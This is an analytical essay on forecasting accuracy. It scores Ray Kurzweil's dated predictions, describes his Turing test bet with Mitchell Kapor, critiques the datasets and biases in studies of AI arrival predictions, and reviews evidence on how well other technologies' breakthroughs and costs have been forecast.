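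Stuart Armstrong wanted outside raters, so in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers marked on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, and together they made 531 assessments, about three per statement. In separately published instructions, Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. He told raters not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements, but also not to penalize trivial ones.

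The volunteers marked 42% of the predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, could choose which predictions to assess. This group was harsher, marking 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

In 2020, 34 volunteers assessed 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. About 24% of their marks were true or weakly true and 65% were false or weakly false. They agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual presence or touch, and marked all five false. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

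The 2022 review gave Kurzweil the lowest score, with 4 of 59 ratable predictions correct, or 7%. It took the predictions from a Wikipedia list that one of his business partners had cited in support of the 86% figure. The correct ones tended to be unexciting, such as continued economic growth. No other futurist in the review scored above 10%, but a programmer writing about his own industry over shorter periods scored about 50%.

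| Scorer | Predictions for | Items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Reviewer, 2022 | Mostly 2009 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that Kurzweil's predictions were surprisingly good and that his own assessment of them was very inaccurate. The conclusion about his self-assessment is well supported. It is harder to judge whether the predictions were surprisingly good, because nobody in 1999 asked other informed people to mark the same statements true or false for comparison.

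### How one sentence gets two marks

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would create most text with speech recognition. He marked the prediction partially correct because dictation apps had just become popular on phones, though he acknowledged that dictation did not produce most text. Armstrong marked it false. They agreed about what had happened and differed only on whether a prediction about most text deserves credit when the technology exists and is spreading.

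Kurzweil also wrote that "cables are disappearing" and that keyboards, printers and displays would communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this correct because he had not said the cables would be gone. Armstrong, whose own desk was full of cables, called it weakly true. The 2022 reviewer marked it as still wrong in 2022.

Kurzweil predicted that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used". He marked this correct because some American soldiers had them and a few companies sold them. The reviewer objected that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so such limited use could not count as a successful prediction. The objection seems right, because on Kurzweil's reading he had predicted almost no change.

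The score also depends on how a rater divides the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first claim was false and the second true. A rater who counts them separately gives him 50%, and one who requires the whole passage to be right gives him 0%. If each paragraph contains four independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, a forecaster could score 70% when rated by the claim but only 24% (0.7⁴) when rated by the paragraph.

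Averaging the marks also changes the scores. In the 2020 assessment, 12% of the individual marks were plain "true". When the 2022 reviewer averaged the marks for each statement, only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) came out as "true". But an average falls near either end of the scale only when the assessors nearly all agree, so averaging also reduced the share of plain "false", from about 50% of marks to 30% of statements. The method makes Kurzweil look less accurate only if one ignores the drop in "false".

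Lenience about dates has little effect on Kurzweil's own score, which falls only from 86% to 78% without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions. Most of the gap between his score and the outside raters' comes from predictions he considered entirely correct.

### Computing power and everyday life

His predictions about computing power were among his most accurate. By 2009 a $500 graphics card could do about 0.9 trillion calculations a second at its peak, so a $1,000 computer came close to the speed he predicted, though peak speed overstates performance in practice.

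In November 2009 the fastest supercomputer sustained 1.76 quadrillion operations a second, about an eleventh of what Kurzweil had predicted. IBM's Sequoia, with a peak speed of 20 quadrillion, did not begin operating until 2012. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", and Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both descriptions fit, because a technology whose speed doubles every year takes about three and a half years to become eleven times as fast.

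He also did well on portable computers, wireless internet access, built-in cameras and music sold as files. But he expected carbon nanotubes to be the main material for circuits by 2019, and chipmakers still use silicon in 2026.

Kurzweil's weakest predictions were about what people would do with the technology. A falling price makes a device affordable, but people also have to prefer it. Typing is silent and easy to correct, so many people kept typing after dictation became accurate. Intelligent highways would have required governments to rebuild roads. He says his law cannot be used to predict which project, company or technical standard will win, yet many of his predictions depended on choices of that kind.

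This weakness does not show in his own marks. He marked 19 of the 26 predictions in the section on computers entirely correct (73%), and 96 of the 121 on everything else, including education, business, politics and the arts (79%).

### The 2019 predictions in 2026

Some people who accept the low scores think Kurzweil was wrong only about the timing. His predictions for 2019 are now seven years past their date, which is long enough to begin checking that view.

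| Prediction for 2019 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers create art and music in every field | True |
| People begin to have deep relationships with automated personalities | True of a minority, which is all that "begin" requires |
| $4,000 in 1999 money buys 20 quadrillion calculations a second | Not quite, even on a generous count |
| Most teaching takes place remotely | True for a time in 2020, then false again |
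| Computers do most of the driving | False, although driverless taxis operate in some cities |
| Household robots are ubiquitous and reliable | False |
| Virtual reality includes fully convincing touch | False |
| Paper books and documents are almost obsolete | False |
| Nobody uses rotating hard drives | False |

The generous count for computing power uses a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 at $2,000. It does up to 3.4 quadrillion operations a second at very low precision. Kurzweil's $4,000 is worth about $8,000 today, which would buy four cards that together do up to 13 quadrillion operations a second, but would leave nothing for the rest of the computer.

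Most of the predictions that came true late are about software that large neural networks made possible. A reader replying to Armstrong in 2020 had already noticed that Kurzweil predicted software better than hardware materials and biology. The remote-teaching prediction came true because of a pandemic unrelated to his reasoning, and stopped being true when schools reopened.

No single correction fits this record. Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 would come true in 2039 if everything arrives ten years late, or in 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he thought, counting from 1999. Sequoia arrived about 13 years after 1999 instead of 10, and the same proportional delay would move 2029 to 2038.

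A dated prediction is false if the event happens late, though a late arrival still supports the forecaster's belief that the thing was possible and that people would want it. Timing matters particularly to Kurzweil, who began studying trends to time his own products and writes that most inventions fail "because their timing is wrong". An investor who built a company around dictation or smart glasses for 2009 would have gone bankrupt waiting for them to catch on.

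### The wager on 2029

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They staked $20,000, which will go to a charity the winner chooses. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which are much stricter than Turing's five minutes of conversation.

In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours each. Every judge then decides whether each candidate is human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. A three-member committee picks the judges and the human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they choose the third member.

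Even a computer that the judges could not tell from a person would meet the ranking requirement only somewhat more than half the time, because the judges would rank the four candidates at random.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules do not say how many the computer must pass. If it has an even chance of passing each of three independent trials, it has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one and a 12.5% chance of passing all three. The committee will have to set the number, which could determine who wins.

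Kurzweil has not claimed victory on weak evidence. In 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Much stronger evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, participants picked it over the person 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

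This comfortably meets Turing's 1950 standard, but it does not settle the bet. A judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new, or ask for work that no person could do so quickly. A computer in 2026 may be more likely to reveal itself by showing too much knowledge than too little, so it has to hide some of its abilities. Someone also has to build a system to pass the test, since AI companies mostly train their models to be useful assistants and to say they are machines.

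Forecasters on the public site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win. In September 2025, the estimate on its question about this bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), was 85%, with 524 participants. The site's median date for an AI to pass a long Turing test with well-informed and adversarial judges was April 2029.

### From extreme to ordinary

In 2010 Kurzweil complained that his critics thought his predictions were off by decades or centuries, not just a few years, or would never come true. By 2025, his date of 2029 was close to the middle of the range of forecasts on Metaculus. Kurzweil had repeated both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), while other people had moved toward his view, largely because of what language models could do.

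Kurzweil has kept one date for a quarter of a century, which is unusual and compares well with I. J. Good, whose central date slipped by sixteen years over eight years. Keeping the date is less impressive if the reasons for it failed. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argued that scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that models of the brain would follow closely behind, and that the brain would supply the design for human-level AI. Language models instead learned mainly from text. If a computer passes the test in 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the year and the importance of computing power, but largely wrong about where the software would come from.

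The prediction could still be wrong even though other forecasters agree with it. An estimate of 85% leaves a 15% chance that Kapor wins, and the forecasters who made it could all be making the same mistake.

The result of the bet may not settle the larger disagreement. Kurzweil made a film in which a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future would then have been correct. Kapor would win the money, and the prediction for 2029 would be wrong. But Kapor would also win if a computer first passed in 2300 or never did, so his victory would not show that the skeptics of 1999 were right. To test that, the two men would have needed to give probabilities for several dates, such as 2029, 2050 and 2100.

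## 2007 to 2016: studies of the whole record of AI predictions

Kurzweil turns 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. In 2007 Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, proposed that people's own ages partly explain the dates they predict, because they hope the singularity will come in time to save them from dying. Testing this idea requires more than one person's dates. Over the next nine years several researchers studied as many AI predictions as they could find, to see whether forecasters shared habits that had nothing to do with AI.

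### The Maes-Garreau law

Kelly got the idea from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her male colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. They expected the first superhuman AI to work out how, so they thought they only had to survive until then. For a talk in 1993, Maes collected every public prediction of mind copying she could find and compared each predicted date with the year its author would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the years matched in every case.

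Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data. With a researcher's help, Kelly collected singularity predictions himself and found that in half the cases the singularity would come before the predictor died, assuming everyone lived to 100. He called the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar with other technologies. The law is that most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

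Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes reported, because it allows any date before death, while she found dates close to a particular age. If people live to 100, everyone under 80 who predicts something twenty years ahead obeys the law, even if they have never thought about dying. Half also falls short of the law's "most", and that figure depends on the assumed lifespan. For example, Kurzweil will see 2045 if he lives to 100 but not if he dies at 90.

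A reader who knew several of the people on Kelly's list complained that their dates were all misleading. Kelly gave 2004 for Bostrom, who spread his probability across the whole century and beyond. That year may come from Bostrom's 1998 paper, which gives it as the earliest date a supercomputer could match the lower estimate of the brain's power. Kelly gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, the start of a range that ran to 2020, and 2070 for Minsky, who had also said 5 to 500 years. Kelly left out Turing and Good, along with several well-known people who expected superintelligent AI long after their own deaths, perhaps because they did not call it the singularity.

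Some of these errors bias the results toward Kelly's law. Replacing a range with its first year always makes the predicted date earlier, and so more likely to fall within the predictor's lifetime.

### 257 predictions, 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature since 1950. Many, such as the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies, had no date. Only 95 could be read as predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

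Few of those 95 predictions gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date. He left the date unchanged if it was only for a partial AI or a superintelligence, since the collection had about as many of one as of the other. For phrases like "within thirty years", he judged the year from the surrounding text.

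The midpoint rule works well for narrow ranges and badly for wide ones. It turns the Singularity Institute's range of 2005 to 2020 into 2012, which is close to the institute's best guess. It would turn McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" into 2229, though he had no particular reason to choose that year.

Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 predictions that they took to be by experts with 33 they took to be by non-experts. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) were that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Graphs of the two groups looked almost identical. The experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody seemed to have any real expertise in predicting when AI would arrive.

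Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and a graph of these looked much like the other two graphs. The paper concluded that recent predictions probably had the same errors as the failed ones.

They found little support for the Maes-Garreau law. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) were within five years of that date. Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012) reported an earlier count of 6 of 37 (16%). If predicted dates were spread evenly from thirty years before people's expected deaths to thirty years after, about 17% would be within five years of the expected death by chance.

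Armstrong also noticed that every dated prediction in the collection from before the 1990s put AI no more than fifty years away. He explained that early skeptics usually called AI impossible, so he had no year to graph for them. By the 2000s, skeptics were more likely to say that it would take a century or two. The collection therefore makes early forecasters as a group look more optimistic than they were. In Michie's 1972 survey, for example, 42% of respondents expected AI to take more than fifty years.

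### When experts judge well

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results before they looked at the data. Psychologists had studied which tasks experts do well, and the two summarized the findings in a table of ten conditions, seven of which apply fairly directly to forecasts of AI.

| Experts tend to judge well when | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They find out whether they were right | Most wait decades, or never find out |
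| They do the same task many times | Human-level AI arrives for the first time only once |
| They agree about what they are judging | They disagree about what counts as human-level |
| They can analyze the problem objectively | Most rely on personal impressions |
| They can split the problem into parts | Some do, but many give one overall guess |
| They have formulas or other aids | There are few, and none with a record of success |
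| People expect them to make some errors | People do |

Feedback matters most for learning to predict well. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the result the next day, and has hundreds of results after a year. An AI researcher who predicts at 30 that human-level AI will arrive in twenty years will be 50 before learning the result, with time for perhaps one more attempt before retiring.

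Forecasters can partly make up for this by dividing the problem into smaller questions, building a model and fitting it to existing data, or making short-term predictions to test their judgment. Armstrong and Sotala noted that when experts do badly, a simple formula built from their own criteria often does better. Moravec and Waltz had used formulas of a kind, but their approach of calculating from hardware works only if AI needs no new ideas.

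Armstrong and Sotala also treated disagreement among experts as evidence against them. If people with similar training and experience give dates fifty years apart, their training probably didn't lead them to those dates. This is a good reason to distrust any one expert's date, but it does not show whether experts' dates as a group are too early or too late.

One reader of Armstrong's post decided to ignore all such predictions as noise. Another replied that people who distrust experts usually end up trusting their own guesses, which are no better tested, and that they should instead allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later. Armstrong and Sotala similarly recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any predicted date.

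### The misread column

The finding about experts was a mistake, as both authors agreed. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached their prediction, but not who was an expert. The column for this had eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority" and 33 had other entries, which matched the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala thought the column must have been misread.

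"Expert authority" apparently meant either that an expert had given an opinion without arguing for it, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who gave reasons would therefore count as a non-expert, as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter did. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article that Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and argued for them in different ways.

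AI Impacts found about ten obviously doubtful classifications among the 95 entries, and another thirty that were doubtful for other reasons. That was enough to make the comparison nearly worthless as evidence about experts. It did show that predictions resting on authority look much like predictions resting on other grounds, which is not very surprising, since Kurzweil, for example, gives roughly the same date whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

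In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim that expert and non-expert predictions do not visibly differ, so it still appears in two publications. The paper's other main results do not depend on the misread column. Of all 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and the test of the Maes-Garreau law did not use the column. The table of conditions came from research on other professions and still gives a reason to doubt experts' dates.

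### The results by profession

AI Impacts cleaned up the collection for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and sorted the people who made the predictions by what they worked on. It removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that weren't really about general AI. It also added some predictions the original search had missed. This left 65 predictions.

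AI Impacts also changed how it dated each statement, using the year from which the person seemed to think AI was more likely than not to exist. Armstrong's rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although people probably mean much the same by both. The new method can record dates later than people actually expect. Someone who agrees that AI will exist by 2060 gets the year 2060, even if they privately expect it by 2030.

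The table gives the median years that AI Impacts found for predictions made since 2000. Armstrong calculated the percentages, which also cover earlier predictions.

| Group | Median year | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
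| Everyone | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, contrary to what the 2012 paper had reported. AGI researchers, who work specifically on general AI, gave a median date 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. Both groups included people who expected AI soon, but few AGI researchers thought it was very far off.

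The medians since 2000 come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead. Among the AI researchers, 27% of predictions fell in that range, compared with the 15% or so expected if their predictions for the next 75 years were spread evenly. But his percentages imply only about 22 predictions by AI researchers, so about six fell in that range when three or four would be expected.

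AI researchers and laypeople gave different dates, but nobody can say whose were more accurate until human-level AI arrives or most of the dates have passed.

The new data allowed another test of the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. If that were true, older predictors would expect a much shorter wait, because they have fewer years left. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Age therefore accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in expected wait.

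AI Impacts concluded in *The Maes-Garreau Law* that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. It might still hold for mind copying, which Maes had studied, because that could save a person from death more directly. The result is also some evidence against the broader idea that people predict AI will arrive when they want it to, but it does not rule that out, because a hopeful 30-year-old and 60-year-old might both say "twenty years". AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner.

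### Three groups of people

In 2016, Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by source. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Eighteen came from a close circle of futurists who had met in the 1990s, mostly on mailing lists such as the Extropians', where Yudkowsky, Hanson and others had argued about the singularity. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources account for 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70%.

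The 18 futurists had read and answered each other for years, so their predictions count as fewer than 18 independent pieces of evidence. If *n* forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With 18 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 18 ÷ 9.5, or about two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be near zero among people who shared arguments, hardware estimates and sometimes dates.

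Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But Kruel asked them all roughly the same questions within about two years, so their answers are more like a small survey than a record of what people had chosen to publish over the decades.

Muehlhauser suspected that the searchers had mostly found what was easy for them to find. They worked for the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website the institute had created. Searchers who knew the machine learning community better might have found quite different predictions. While reading about the history of AI for other reasons, Muehlhauser came across several predictions that were missing from the collection. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any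 pattern in it. That seems right, and it applies equally to the pattern of 15 to 25 years.

### Optimists in the field and in print

People who think AI is close have more reason to work on it, which could make AI researchers' predictions too early even if every researcher reasons carefully. Suppose a group of equally well-informed students guess how long human-level AI will take, and their guesses are spread evenly between 10 and 100 years. The median guess is 55 years. If the students who guess less than 40 years are three times as likely as the others to go into AI, the median among those who go into AI is 35 years, even though they know no more than the others.

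AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gaps between groups' predictions as a rough upper limit on selection bias. The limit is about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers, and several more for AI researchers compared with everyone else. The bias also affects the overall median, because 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000 came from people in AGI or the rest of AI.

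The same gaps could also arise because people who work on general AI understand it better and may therefore expect it sooner. The predictions were also made over at least twelve years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers' predictions were older on average. Selection probably explains some of the difference, but these data can't show how much.

Near dates are also more likely to get into print. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to write about what worries them and what will surprise their readers, and human-level AI in ten years is more worrying and surprising than human-level AI in a hundred. Someone writing a book about life in 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then. If they don't, they may leave it out, so no prediction is recorded.

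The people who gathered the predictions sometimes introduced bias themselves. The original collection included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor, as a prediction of AI by 2029, but not Kapor's side. In another case, people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collection recorded "70 years" for those who chose the first answer and left out everyone else, so the number came from whoever wrote the question.

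AI Impacts estimated the effect of publication by comparing public statements with surveys, where people answer because someone asked them. In seven comparisons between similar groups, the surveys' medians ranged from two years earlier than the statements' to 23 years later. AI Impacts estimated overall that publication makes the median date too early by less than a decade. Selection into the field may therefore affect the dates more than publication does, and surveys of AI researchers do not remove that effect.

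### Is AI always twenty years away?

About a third of the predictions in the 2012 collection were for human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. This was the most common range, but most predictions fell outside it. The collection therefore only partly supports the common saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away, which people usually repeat to dismiss the latest date.

The saying that AI is always twenty years away also fits few of the best-known forecasters. It would fit someone whose predicted date moved one year later every year. Good's date moved two years later per year during the 1960s, Kurzweil's has stayed the same, and Yudkowsky's moved earlier between 1996 and 2001.

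A better test is whether people in different periods expected to wait equally long. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the wait it implied. Predictions made before 2000 had a similar spread of waits to those made after. This supports the saying only weakly, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other.

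The oldest predictions do not fit, because all six from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is 1 in 64. The early forecasters who published dates were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones. Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and they were no more optimistic than respondents to modern surveys, so the difference may hold only for those who published.

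Armstrong and Sotala had instead compared the failed predictions with the whole collection. AI Impacts argued that this test was faulty. If equal numbers of people had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, then by 2011 three of the four sets of 10-year predictions would have failed, along with two of the 20-year sets and one of the 30-year sets. Half of the failures would be 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions, even though how people predict had not changed. Short predictions fail first, so failed predictions should look shorter than the whole collection. If they look the same, how people predict has probably changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. With only 15 failures, however, the similarity may not mean anything.

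A forecaster can reasonably predict the same wait every year. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not arrived already, will always have a median wait of about twenty years. Moving the date back is not making excuses, because the expected decay date of a radioactive atom also moves back for as long as the atom has not decayed. But this forecast assumes that decades of research have not changed the chance of success. A fixed wait therefore suggests that forecasters are learning little from events, which is a weaker criticism than saying they are always wrong.

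More recently, the expected wait has shortened. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had moved substantially over the previous five years, from the middle of the century toward the near term. If experts had kept predicting AI twenty years ahead, their dates would have moved five years later over that period.

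It is also too early to judge the predictions that prompted the 2012 study. Someone who said in 2012 that human-level AI would take 15 to 25 years was predicting a date between 2027 and 2037. In December 2026, the AGI researchers' median of 2033 looks much more plausible than the median of 2101 from people outside the field, although the AGI researchers had the most obvious reason to be biased. Adding the full two decades that AI Impacts thought selection might explain would have moved the AGI researchers' median to 2053.

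## How well breakthroughs in other technologies have been dated

AI forecasters may have done badly because the arrival of AI is unusually hard to predict, or because nobody predicts the arrival of new technology well. If AI is the exception, forecasts of other technologies should have been more accurate. Several researchers have checked how old forecasts turned out.

### Old forecasts, marked later

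In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The book lists one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century, including pocket telephones and programmed dreams.

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists judge Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts, and the panel rated fewer than half of them good and timely. Kahn and Wiener had called the forecast developments "very likely", which suggests a probability of at least 80%. If they meant 80% for every item and exactly half came true, their average Brier score is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

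About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, far more than in any other field. This makes it hard to blame the early AI dates on computing being unpredictable. But Kahn and Wiener could count on electronics getting cheaper every year, and many of their computing forecasts were about uses for cheaper electronics. Moravec could use the same trend to predict when the hardware would arrive, but not the software.

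Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference in 2018, when they assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons.

Older forecasts did about as well as Kahn and Wiener's. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Armstrong and Sotala's similar claim about AI experts came from a misread column, but Wise's result suggests that such a finding would not have been surprising.

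Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so skeptics who expect things to stay the same are making a forecast that is about as likely to be wrong. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and the same was true of Kurzweil's.

In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, or looked ahead over shorter periods. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen at all, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, so readers can't correct dates for new technologies by shifting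 them all in one direction. A 2012 report by Carie Mullins describes how the team collected and scored the forecasts.

### Why the scores are hard to use

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asked how far to trust forecasts ten or more years ahead, because his employer relied on them when making grants. He looked at several of these studies, including Albright's, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. He also had trouble learning from a new study of long-range forecasts that he commissioned from the 2013 paper's research team.

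Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation by 2000 would range "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that can only pass IQ tests would count as high-IQ, or one that beats people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997.

A strict judge marks nearly all precise forecasts wrong. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, when it was about 370. Both forecasts were wrong but would have been useful to anyone planning for 2000. A vague forecast of "rapid population growth" would have scored better, even though it would have been less useful to planners.

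Hardly any of the forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. The studies also lack a baseline, such as the score a simple rule or a poll of educated people would have got on the same questions. Without one, the 80% for computers and communication might reflect good judgment or easy questions. The 2013 study did compare its forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser found the comparison unconvincing.

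The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever checked the results.

These objections weaken the overall percentages most. Albright and Wise can't establish whether "half right" is typical for a careful forecaster. Comparisons within a study are somewhat more reliable because the same judges marked both sets of forecasts, though forecasts about computing may still have been easier than forecasts about medicine. The remaining conclusions are fairly modest. Using trends helps, nearer dates are easier to predict, and knowing a field does not reliably make someone good at dating its breakthroughs.

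The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts on politics for numerical probabilities on precise questions, such as whether a country's borders would change. A random guesser's score on such a question is known in advance. The forecasts looked one to 25 years ahead, but when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates. People often cite him for the claim that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Muehlhauser rechecked the figures and found that accuracy had declined toward chance, but by less than he had assumed. Tetlock has been more pessimistic, writing that there is no evidence that forecasters of politics or economics "can predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

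In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published the results of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Building a bomb takes years and a visible program, while a border can move because a government suddenly collapses. Expertise may help with dates when an event requires long preparation that experts can watch.

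### What a trend can date

People forecast the costs of technology better than any other part of it. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas on 62 technologies. They forecast each technology's costs using only the data up to some past year, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The most accurate, by a small margin, was a rule that the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under this rule, each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. A generalized Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows by a fairly steady percentage each year.

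Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong. Lafond has since described a decade of this research in *Forecasting Technological Progress*. In their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by an average amount each year plus a random bump. In its simplest form, the typical error of a forecast is

error in log cost ≈ σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of past data, and σ is the typical size of the yearly bump. The τ under the root comes from the bumps still to come, which partly cancel each other out. The τ²/m comes from having measured the average rate imperfectly. A slightly wrong slope does little harm over five years and a lot over forty.

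A forecaster who wants to know when the cost will cross a threshold needs the error in years. If a cost falls by 10% a year and turns out to be 30% higher than expected, it will reach the threshold about three years late. In general, the error in log cost has to be divided by μ, the average yearly fall:

error in years ≈ (σ ÷ μ) × √(τ + τ²/m)

The table uses 30 years of data and a yearly bump of 15%. The rate of 10% a year is about right for solar panels, and the faster rate of 40% is closer to the rate for computing.

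| Years until the trend crosses the threshold | Typical error if cost falls 10% a year | Typical error if cost falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 20 | 8.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 40 | 14.5 years | 3.6 years |

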